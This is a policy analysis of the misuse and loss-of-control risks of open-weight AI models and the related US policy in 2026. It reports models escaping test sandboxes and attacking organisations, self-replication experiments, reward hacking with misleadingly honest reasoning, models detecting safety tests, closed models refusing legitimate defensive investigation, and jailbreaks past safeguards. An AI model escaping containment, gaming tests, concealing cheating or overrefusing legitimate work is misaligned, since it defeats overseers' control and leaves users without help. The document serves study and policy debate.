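In the two best-documented attacks, the attackers used models running on someone else's computers. DeepSeek could have sold the Zhuhai hacker the same service without ever publishing its weights. Publication mattered more for APT28, because it allowed an American website to offer a Chinese model. Both hosting companies could have blocked the attackers if they had monitored use closely enough, so these attacks are stronger evidence of the danger of weak safeguards than of downloadable weights.

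However, attacks with privately run models are probably missing from the record, because their logs are only on the attacker's machine and not with a hosting company. Unit 42 saw the Zhuhai hacker's files because the agent accidentally exposed the hacker's entire home directory to the internet when told to start a file server. Criminals are certainly interested in open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them.

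Attackers use closed models too. In September 2025 Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The September attacks achieved more than any recorded campaign that used an open model, although Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. According to *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update that Bengio chaired, skilled attackers who get ten attempts can bypass safeguards about half the time.

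Safeguards still slow attackers down and cause them to lose accounts. The Zhuhai hacker also tried OpenAI's tools, which refused requests that broke the rules, and OpenAI disabled an account it linked to the campaign. TeamT5's chief analyst said Chinese hackers would like to use Western models but choose DeepSeek because it is less restrictive. An open model therefore adds some misuse risk even where a closed one could do the job, though a second open model adds much less than the first.

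### Biology

Someone planning a biological attack would have to choose a pathogen, obtain or build it, grow it, keep it stable and spread it. Language models help mainly with the parts that depend on knowledge, such as planning the work and suggesting why an experiment failed. They don't provide equipment, materials or laboratory skill, and a supplier that screens its orders could refuse to sell the DNA needed to build the pathogen. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that, because of these practical barriers, it is very uncertain how much AI raises the real-world risk.

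There appears to be no public record of anyone using an open-weight model in a biological attack. This is weak reassurance, because such attacks are rare and a single successful one could kill more people than thousands of hacks.

Specialised biology tools, such as those that design proteins, may matter as much as chatbots. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. About one in seven of the best tools is therefore both risky and free to download. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. Novices would struggle to use most of these tools, but a capable language model could learn to operate them for them. If so, a general open-weight model could be more dangerous than tests of its own biological knowledge suggest.

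### Systems that no developer can watch or switch off

Open release may be linked to loss of control in four ways. The most obvious is that a developer can't monitor a private copy of a model or shut it down.

The best evidence on monitoring comes from closed models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout 2026) reports that the models combined several previously unknown software flaws and were then able to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic then reported that its models had also got onto the open internet and attacked three organisations. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, both companies found out only days or weeks later.

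Two of the best-funded AI companies missed what their own models were doing, so developer oversight is evidently less reliable than it sounds. But when the companies found out, they still had the only copies and could change how they tested the models. If the models had been open-weight, thousands of people could have run similar tests, many with weaker isolation and no duty to report an escape.

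Whoever runs an open model can still switch it off, and so can the cloud company renting out the hardware. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. That claim is reasonable for a bank with a good security team, which may watch its own copy more closely than a distant developer would. The danger comes from operators who leave an agent running with broad permissions and don't check on it.

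### Further training by careless people

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways its user doesn't intend. Özcan and colleagues describe models accidentally losing their refusals, which mostly creates a misuse problem because the models still do what people ask. The loss-of-control worry is that careless training could give a model bad aims of its own.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found something like this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The training had nothing to do with ethics, yet OpenAI's GPT-4o then gave malicious or anti-human answers to about 20% of selected ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model that APT28's malware used, showed the same effect less often.

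The researchers got the worse result from a closed model, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, so keeping weights private doesn't remove this risk. But a developer that offers fine-tuning can at least inspect the data and withdraw the altered model. The experiment supports the idea that careless training can produce bad behaviour. However, writing alarming answers is far from pursuing a harmful plan over days, and the experiment doesn't show that careless training can produce a system nobody can stop.

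### Copies that keep themselves running

In the most dramatic loss-of-control scenario, a model copies itself to new computers, pays or steals to keep them running, and moves on when somebody tries to shut it down. A closed model would first have to steal its weights from its developer's data centre, while an open model could download a public copy.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues told two open-weight models to replicate themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B created a separate working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. The title overstates the result. The researchers supplied the computer, gave the instruction and did not try to stop the copying, so the models mainly had to move files and start a program.

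The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) broke self-replication into 20 kinds of task. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 kinds. Models could rent computers and write programs that spread, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models weren't yet a credible threat. Models have improved greatly since then, so that conclusion is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

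Hardware limits the largest open models more than it limits small ones. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take only about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but running it is harder. Sixteen GPUs would cost about $770 a day at $2 an hour each, which is probably too low a price for the chips K3 needs. A runaway copy would have to earn or steal that much without attracting attention. A model like gpt-oss-20b could hide on an ordinary computer, but it is probably not capable enough to survive for long against people trying to remove it.

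Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The July escapes cast some doubt on that judgement but don't refute it, since the companies regained control.

### Do open weights shorten the lead or slow the race?

The remaining way open release affects risk is through the companies that build the best closed models. A company well ahead of its rivals can take time to work on safety, but it has less time for this if open-weight models catch up faster.

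Dean Ball, who helped draft the plan as a White House adviser and now works at OpenAI, made the economic part of this argument. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that AI companies recover their costs in the few months after a model's release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay is therefore expensive. For example, a company that spends an extra month on safety tests loses a sixth of its most profitable period if it has a six-month lead, and a third if its lead is three months.

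After Moonshot announced K3, Ball wrote in a post that onusoz (2026) reproduced that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI development. Ball's reason was that they "deter further AI capex", which is company spending on data centres and chips. If a free model soon does most of what a paid one does, investors expect less profit and put up less money. Ball thought a world dominated by open weights would probably end with the state paying for AI as a public service, or "full AI communism".

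Critics disagree with different parts of this argument. In his Interconnects essay on Kimi K3, Lambert accepted that open models reduce the profits closed companies can reinvest and the amount investors will pay for their shares. But he thought the resulting slowdown was good for society because it allows more time to deal with new capabilities and leaves a few companies with less power.

Stout denied that free alternatives necessarily reduce investment. Linux, a free operating system, copied much of what Windows does, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud industry on it. Stout also thought Ball was inconsistent in claiming both that the frontier is valuable and that free models will remove the reason to pay for it. Tunguz, an investor, added that competition usually speeds up innovation, and pointed to OpenAI halving the cost of running its models.

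Ball's two claims can both be true, because the best model can be very valuable for a short time. Investment depends on how long it stays that valuable. The Linux comparison is imperfect, since nobody had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on each new version before finding out whether it worked. But Stout is right that free models create new business for companies that sell products and services used with them. Nvidia and Amazon may invest more because of open weights even if OpenAI invests less.

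There is some evidence that customers do switch. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new K3 subscriptions three days after unveiling the model, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. The report doesn't show how many of Moonshot's customers left an American company, or whether any investor changed plans as a result. Ball and Lambert also have a stake in the dispute, since Ball works for a company that sells closed models and Lambert campaigns for open ones.

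The two economic effects have opposite implications for safety. Less money would slow frontier development and leave more time to prepare, but a shorter selling period would mean that a company lost more by pausing to test. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Anthropic and OpenAI, which Lambert ranked first and second in July 2026, just ahead of K3, also face competitive pressure from each other, not only from open models.

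### The case for ranking misuse first

State-backed hackers have already misused open models to attack real victims, using methods available to anyone. Both recorded escapes, by contrast, involved closed models at companies that were testing the limits of their newest systems, so publishing weights did not contribute to either.

The most capable systems raise the most concern about loss of control, and they are usually closed. If a model deceives its operators or breaks out of a test, it will probably do so first inside the company that built it. Stopping all open releases would not remove that danger, but it would do more against misuse, because refusals and account bans work only while the developer keeps the weights private.

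A supporter of open release could accept this ranking and still think the added danger is small. Ball, who disliked the economics, thought models as capable as K3 made the world a little more dangerous, but not enough for people to notice. Lambert argued that even openly releasing Claude Mythos, a much stronger closed model, would have had relatively minor consequences in July 2026. Both expected the danger to grow as models improved, and Lambert thought it much safer for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appeared.

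Defenders also have a reasonable chance of keeping up with hackers. The framework that Google and Mandiant described attacked flaws that already had fixes, so organisations that installed updates quickly were protected. Developers can also keep some hacking skills out of their models. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported that Moonshot removed data about hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and practice environments, while keeping general coding. The company said it didn't want its open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability. It is unclear how well this worked, because a model that is excellent at ordinary programming can learn a lot about breaking programs from modest further training.

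### The case for ranking loss of control first

The argument for ranking loss of control above misuse depends on the scale of the harm and whether it can be reversed. Most cyberattacks do limited damage, and victims can restore their systems. If a capable model permanently escaped human control, there might be no recovery. Even a small chance of this could outweigh a great many ransomware attacks. Özcan and colleagues argue that, for open models in general, the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

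Defences are weaker here as well. Nobody knows how to train a model so that it reliably does what its operators want. If an open model turns out to have a dangerous tendency, a single operator who keeps running the old copy could cause a disaster.

Misuse can also lead to loss of control. Somebody could deliberately tell an open model to spread, make money and resist shutdown, as a crime or for amusement, and then be unable to stop it. Ball imagined a future headline about a self-replicating agent escaping from a Chinese lab. With open weights, such an agent could just as well escape from someone running a model at home.

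If an American company releases another open model, the existence of a Chinese equivalent matters less for loss of control than for misuse, because a power company or government agency that refuses to run Chinese software might give an American model access to important systems. The effect on closed companies' profits could also be larger, because an American model competes for customers who would never have considered a Chinese one. Still, many of these organisations would otherwise have used a closed model that was more capable and therefore possibly more dangerous if it failed.

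On balance, the American open releases of 2025 and 2026 matter more for misuse than for loss of control. Loss of control could do more damage, but open release adds little to that risk while open models lack the skills to survive on their own and closed models are already escaping from their tests. Misuse has real victims, and it is clear how publishing a model helps attackers, even if one more American model helps them only slightly.

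This judgement depends on open models staying behind closed ones. AISI found that two leading open models were four and five months behind on narrow hacking tasks, but warned that this doesn't predict future lags. If future lags are similar, open models could soon match the systems that broke into Hugging Face, unless developers like Moonshot succeed in keeping those skills out of their models. Anyone who could rent enough GPUs could then repeat OpenAI's test, using whatever isolation they judged sufficient.

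## What do safety researchers and defenders gain from American open models?

The same access that lets people remove a model's refusals also lets them study how it works internally. Safety researchers gain a lot from this, mostly from small and medium-sized models that add little danger. Defenders gain too, although the best-documented cases involve a Chinese model.

### Research that needs the weights

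As a model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which can hold information that doesn't appear in its answer. The user of a closed model normally sees only the answer, but someone with the weights can also record the activations, or change them and see how the answer changes.

Open weights help researchers find out whether a model can tell a test from real use. A model that can tell the difference may behave well only during the test. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues looked for signs of this awareness in the activations of 15 open models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. The signal grew with model size along a power law, so each doubling in size multiplied it by about the same factor. A researcher could use the curve to guess how aware a larger model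 will be, but a trillion-weight model is far larger than any in the study.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to write code one way in tests and another way in ordinary use. When they added a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations during tests, it behaved as it did in ordinary use. If testers could do this reliably, it would be harder for a model to behave well only during tests.

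AISI has used American open models to check a result from a closed one. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in its training exercises also misbehaved on unrelated tests. AISI had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training, so it couldn't tell whether other models would do the same. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes AISI's attempt to repeat the experiment on two sizes of Ai2's Olmo 3 and both gpt-oss models.

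The researchers gave the models programming problems and rewarded them for programs that passed an automatic test. A model could cheat in three ways, such as ending its program before the checks ran. In one version, the researchers described these tricks in the instructions and asked the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles and papers describing the tricks, then gave it no hints.

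With the hints, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings. With only the invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither gpt-oss model did. Misbehaviour beyond cheating was uneven. In one of the worst runs, an Olmo model gave bad responses in 65% of trials on a test about framing a colleague, but in no more than 5.5% on the other tests reported.

Developers sometimes penalise a model during training for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The team also found that, under a strong penalty, the model still learned to cheat but more often wrote reasoning in which it seemed to be solving the problem honestly. Anthropic had not described this effect, which is worrying because developers read a model's reasoning to catch cheating.

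AISI's study doesn't settle whether Anthropic's finding holds in general, since the models and exercises differed and larger models might behave worse. But Golechha and colleagues published their code and some of the altered models, so anyone can investigate further. AISI could not have released altered copies of Claude. Because nobody can withdraw Olmo 3 or gpt-oss, other teams will be able to start from exactly the same models years from now.

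### What published training data adds

AISI chose Olmo because Ai2 publishes the models' training data, training methods and saved versions from each stage. So the team could add the invented documents partway through a model's training, as Anthropic had, without paying to train a model from scratch. With gpt-oss, the team had to start from the finished model, which OpenAI had already trained to behave well. That may be why the gpt-oss models didn't learn to cheat from the documents.

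Published data also helped researchers check whether their methods for finding hidden flaws work. They usually test these methods on "model organisms", which are models trained to have a known flaw. They usually add the flaw with a short period of extra training at the end, which might make it unrealistically easy to find.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested that suspicion on small Olmo 2 and Gemma 3 models with about a billion weights each. They trained three harmless quirks into the models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. Using seven training methods, they produced 61 models. For one method, they took the data Ai2 had used late in Olmo's training, changed part of it to fit the quirk, and reran that stage. The model then acquired the quirk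 alongside its normal habits, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise.

The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried four ways of detecting it from the models' activations. The training method strongly affected how easily they could find a quirk. Quirks mixed into Olmo's normal training were often harder to find, as were many of those in 96 further models they made by distillation.

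Earlier successes at finding planted flaws therefore probably overstate how well the same tools would find natural ones. The researchers could make their most realistic comparison only because Ai2 had published its data. However, their models were tiny, and a trait like a fondness for Italian food is very different from a plan to deceive.

### Defending networks and private data

Security teams handle information they don't want to share. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a study of AI in the security centres that monitor company networks, surveyed 18 practitioners. Thirteen named privacy as an obstacle to using AI, and six named cost. The study then compared GLM-5.2 with two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on four tasks that involve turning attack reports into warnings for others.

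GLM-5.2 matched the closed models at classifying attackers' techniques and at removing confidential details from reports. It did worse at picking out indicators of an attack, such as internet addresses, and only about half of its answers on that task were right. It also made the most connections that the evidence didn't support.

At list prices, the whole set of tests cost $75 with the open model GLM-5.2, $84 with GPT-5.5 and $207 with Opus 4.8. Privacy is a much better reason than a $9 saving to choose an open model over GPT-5.5, at least for removing confidential details from reports. A company that sends an unredacted report to an outside service has already disclosed those details.

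Open models can also do work that closed ones refuse. After OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate. According to Brookings, both models refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish analyzing an attack from launching one. The staff then used a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed, which helped them work out how the break-in happened. This is a single case, told by a company whose business is open models, but it shows a real defensive use for them where refusals by closed models were an obstacle.

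Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to a small group of organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had similar tools. *Model Panic*, from the American free-market think tank R Street, reports that within weeks the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open models in parallel. The models Aisle used were American. R Street doesn't report whether the firms told the models where to look, which would have made the search far easier. The results are good evidence that cheap open models can help find flaws, but weaker evidence that they can replace the best closed ones.

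Open models can also screen messages passing through other systems. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges messages against rules that its user writes. A small company can use it to moderate a chat service without sending customers' messages elsewhere. IBM, Nvidia and Alibaba publish similar tools. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such filters as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. There appears to be little public evidence of how much abuse these tools have prevented.

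### Making open models harder to misuse

In the same overview, AISI identifies two techniques as especially important for open models: choosing training data carefully and giving auditors full access so they can test what a model does after tampering. AISI doesn't expect any current method to guarantee safety.

The main experiment on training data is reported in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, with AISI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. A list of warning terms flagged between 8 and 10% of the documents. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all of these. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored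 harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still did badly on questions about hazardous biology, and filtering had not harmed their other abilities. Attackers could undo earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, in several hundred steps or fewer. The effect of filtering also lasted through further training on ordinary text, so a business that fine-tuned such a model would be unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

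Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it, and the filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a summary of the relevant paper. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal handling of a dangerous subject, blocked this approach. But no combination of defences held up when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the documents. They point out that anyone able to find the right document could read it without a model, though a model that can explain the document expertly is still more useful than a search engine.

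The experiment also tested knowledge of facts, so it provides little evidence about whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which costs roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour, whereas OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with a million dollars.

OpenAI cut back the biology data used to train gpt-oss, but this made no substantial difference, so the details of filtering evidently matter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from the research so far that filtering works better for removing a whole field of science than for removing a narrow topic or a general tendency, such as rudeness. It leaves open whether filtering can work for hacking.

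Attempts to make refusals permanent have been less successful. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of which had special defences. It counted only attacks that left most of the model's general ability intact. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full and convincing help with harmful requests, every model reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack against it. Most of the models were small, but nothing in the results suggests that current methods of protecting refusals would stop a determined attacker.

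### Would Chinese weights do just as well?

For a lot of research they would. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* also looked at papers that use several families of models, which are mostly about AI itself. These are the shares for the first half of 2026:

| Family | Developer's country | Share of papers using it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | China | 62.1% |
| Llama | United States | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | China | 26.2% |
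| Gemma | United States | 14.6% |
| Mistral | France | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | United States | 6.4% |

Among papers that used a single model family and had no visible link to China, 18.5% used a non-Chinese open model and 9.2% used a Chinese one. American models therefore matter more to Western scientists than they appear to from the overall totals. However, these figures cover all of science, and safety researchers may choose models differently.

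Some safety studies show how interchangeable American and Chinese open models are. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) studies lasting ways to remove the bad behaviour that models can pick up from training on insecure code. The researchers worked mainly on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b because the behaviour was weak in Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B, but they found the same trend in the larger Qwen3-8B. AISI's Model Transparency team has run steering experiments on GLM-5, a Chinese model released in February 2026.

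American models do add variety. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families so that its results wouldn't depend on one company's training methods. In AISI's cheating experiment, even two American families behaved differently. Without Llama, Gemma, Olmo and gpt-oss, researchers would find it harder to tell whether a finding applies to language models in general or only to Qwen.

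Olmo was the hardest model to replace, because the leading Chinese developers publish weights without the full training data. The K2-Horizon models from Abu Dhabi now offer an alternative, but they only came out in November 2026. The government's grant to Ai2 may therefore do more for safety research than encouraging companies to publish only weights.

For defenders, the usual argument for American models is trust. A bank might worry that a foreign developer has trained a model to write insecure code when it sees a certain phrase. Brookings answers that anyone can inspect an open model, and that critics of Chinese models offer little or no evidence of a threat to national security. But inspection can miss hidden flaws. Szablewski and colleagues had trouble finding quirks they had planted themselves, in models a few hundred times smaller than GLM-5.2. If inspection can't rule out a hidden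 flaw, a cautious buyer has to rely on the developer's reputation and on being able to sue.

Testing a model's behaviour has similar problems. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research found Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 recognised a safety test and adjusted its answers 60% of the time, compared with 39% for GLM-5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A good score from such a model is therefore weaker evidence that it will behave safely in real use. But AISI has found that Anthropic's closed models can also tell tests from real use, so this is a poor reason to single out Chinese models.

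### Does American leadership make open models safer?

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that American leadership on open models would make AI safer worldwide. The United States has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity and a strong lead in safety research, so it is well placed to develop safeguards that users can't easily remove. It could build these into its own releases and share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. If the United States withdrew, models from less careful Chinese developers would replace its models.

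American developers have at least reported more about safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* checked the documents for the most downloaded model from each of ten developers, all released between January and October 2025. Eight of the ten are American or Chinese companies:

| Model | Country | Choosing data for safety | Tests after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 (IBM) | United States | a section | none reported |
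| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | United States | a paragraph | a separate paper |
| Nemotron Nano (Nvidia) | United States | a paragraph | none reported |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | United States | a paragraph | none reported |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | United States | a few sentences | none reported |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | China | a few sentences | none reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | none reported | none reported |
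| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | China | none reported | none reported |

The other two models, from LG in South Korea and a Chinese university group, came with no report of either. All five American companies wrote something about their data, but only OpenAI published tests of a tampered model. Developers may do more than they write down, and what they report doesn't prove that a model is safe.

It is harder to show that anyone abroad followed their example. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable tests. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training a year later, but nothing suggests it was copying an American release. Chinese developers also don't need an American model to learn how to filter data, because O'Brien and colleagues published their method, code and models.

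Criminals can switch to Chinese models, so American leadership in open models would reduce misuse only if Chinese developers adopted the same safeguards or fell well behind. The argument for American leadership is stronger for accidents, because honest users benefit when they pick a model that resists hijacking and keeps its safety training.

Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety standards. He also wants agencies to favour such models where they need to run or customise their own, and suggests that the leading closed developers sell others the right to distil their models. The funding would attach a safety condition to public money, which the Action Plan didn't do, but it would also pay companies to publish models closer to the frontier. The safety standard would have to rest largely on methods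 like filtering, which researchers have tested convincingly only on small models and in biology.

### Could vetted access to closed models replace open weights?

A developer can instead give its best closed model to defenders it has checked, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The defenders get a stronger tool than any open model, and criminals don't get a copy. This is a strong argument for restricted access when the goal is to find flaws in important software, because defenders can use the time before open models catch up, which AISI calls preparation time.

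R Street replies that Glasswing restricted the model but didn't stop the capability from spreading, since other firms soon got similar results with open models. Even if that is right, defenders who could use Mythos itself still had a head start on attackers who had to build something similar. The more persuasive objection is that a hand-picked group won't include most hospitals, small companies or volunteers who maintain free software. Defenders can also lose access. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, both models went offline worldwide for 18 days.

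Some of the other drawbacks look fixable. A developer could give vetted investigators a version with fewer refusals, which would have helped Hugging Face in July. Privacy is harder to fix, because a team that can't send its data outside needs to run a model on its own machines.

Vetted access can also support some safety research. Anthropic gave AISI an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and AISI found that it often refused to help with safety research tasks. But AISI used Olmo and gpt-oss for its experiment on cheating because it had no access to Claude's weights. A company might let outsiders read activations on its own computers, but it is much less likely to let them train a badly behaved copy and publish it for others to study. For the most capable systems, Özcan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which only verified users receive the weights, though a single leak would make such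 a model permanently public.

Vetted access would probably give large, well-connected defenders most of what they could gain from a frontier open model, at less risk. It wouldn't replace open weights for private work or for most of the research described here. But apart from the steering experiments on GLM-5, that research used models with fewer than 120 billion weights, and GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models when security teams found it useful. So American companies can provide most of these benefits without publishing anything close to their best models. The main loss would be to research on behaviour that appears only in the largest systems, because outside researchers would still depend on the access developers allowed.

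## Did official endorsement make later restriction harder?

The AI Action Plan's endorsement of open models probably made them a little harder to restrict in 2026, but lobbying by technology companies and fear of losing ground to China had a much larger effect. The administration considered barring Chinese open models that summer but backed away, then left open models from every country out of its new testing programme. The best evidence that the plan mattered is that Michael Kratsios, who had signed it, publicly cited it to deny that the government was turning against open weights.

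### How an endorsement could get in the way

White House praise for open models could make it harder for the administration to restrict them later in three ways. Companies and researchers might build on open models because they expect official support to last, and would then fight a change that cost them money. Officials might hesitate to contradict a policy the president had announced. And opponents of a restriction could quote the government's own statements, including the plan's statement that release is "fundamentally up to the developer".

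If the plan had these effects, some sign of them should appear in the events of 2026. Opponents of restriction would have quoted it, officials would have treated it as a commitment, and the companies it helped would have been prominent among the objectors.

Proposals that cover American weights are a better test of whether the endorsement made restriction harder, because the plan called for American open models. Proposals aimed only at Chinese models are a poor test, since an official could bar Kimi K3 and consistently argue that American developers would gain the customers.

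The administration was already debating restrictions around the time it published the plan. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that officials considered in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. That summer, it also circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning. The White House also considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for any breach.

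Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all four. They may have cited the plan, but their dislike of regulation hardly depended on it.

### The June order ruled out mandatory licences

By the spring of 2026 closed models such as Claude Mythos were finding serious software flaws, and the administration wanted a way to check new models before release. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. In May Trump cancelled a stricter version of an executive order, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. He signed a narrower one on 2 June.

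Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary review. Developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners. It adds that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or releasing new models.

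This wording favours open releases, since publishing weights is one way to release a model. But the order mentions neither open models nor the plan. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, David Sacks and National Economic Council deputy director Ryan Baasch pushed for the clause. Sacks also secured the 30-day limit and kept the review voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. He had signed the plan's introduction a year earlier, and his influence on both documents probably explains their resemblance.

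The clause also rules out only one reading of one section of the order. Congress could still require licences, and an agency could still use its powers under other laws.

### Ten days later, the government restricted two closed models

In an export control directive received on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

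In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the concern to be that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

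According to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, signed by Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and three other senators, the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. According to the same letter, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. It came ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming mandatory licences, so the government evidently didn't stick to its stated restraint for long. The plan had no obvious bearing on the case, because both models were closed, and Anthropic didn't mention the plan in its protest.

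The case suggests a simpler reason why the government treats open and closed models differently. Commerce could stop people using Fable because Anthropic could switch it off, but no developer can switch off a model once its weights are published. An official choosing where to intervene would naturally start with models that developers can still withdraw, whatever the White House had said about open ones.

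### The July push against Chinese models

Early in July an unnamed senior White House official signalled that further action on Chinese open models was possible. At the same briefing, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told reporters that the president's vision depended on "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", according to Semafor. So the administration was promoting open models while leaving itself room to restrict some of them.

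After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the restrictions that officials had rejected in 2025 were under consideration again. Sriram Krishnan, one of the advisers who had opposed them, had left the White House, and officials worried about national security had gained influence. Axios reported on 20 July that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models.

The plan's text did not change between July 2025 and July 2026, but the push for a ban revived anyway. Supporters in key positions seem to have protected open models more than the plan did.

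*The New York Times* later reconstructed the debate from the accounts of more than half a dozen current and former officials and industry figures. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises its report. Three senior officials debated for weeks whether to intervene: Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary; Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff; and Lutnick, the commerce secretary. They considered sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. They also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

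Officials also changed their objection that week. Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, and Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for such theft. But Kratsios defended legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the government punish Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights.

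The endorsement may have had its largest effect here. Because the administration had publicly supported open models, it had a reason to accuse Moonshot of stealing rather than criticize it for publishing K3. However, officials might have alleged theft even without the plan, because that charge is easier to make and requires no argument about how dangerous K3 is.

Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* on 24 July that additions to the Entity List seemed certain, and suspected that the golden age of open weights was ending. Three days later, Moonshot published K3's weights. There appears to be no public record that the administration has since barred Americans from using them.

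### The companies that objected

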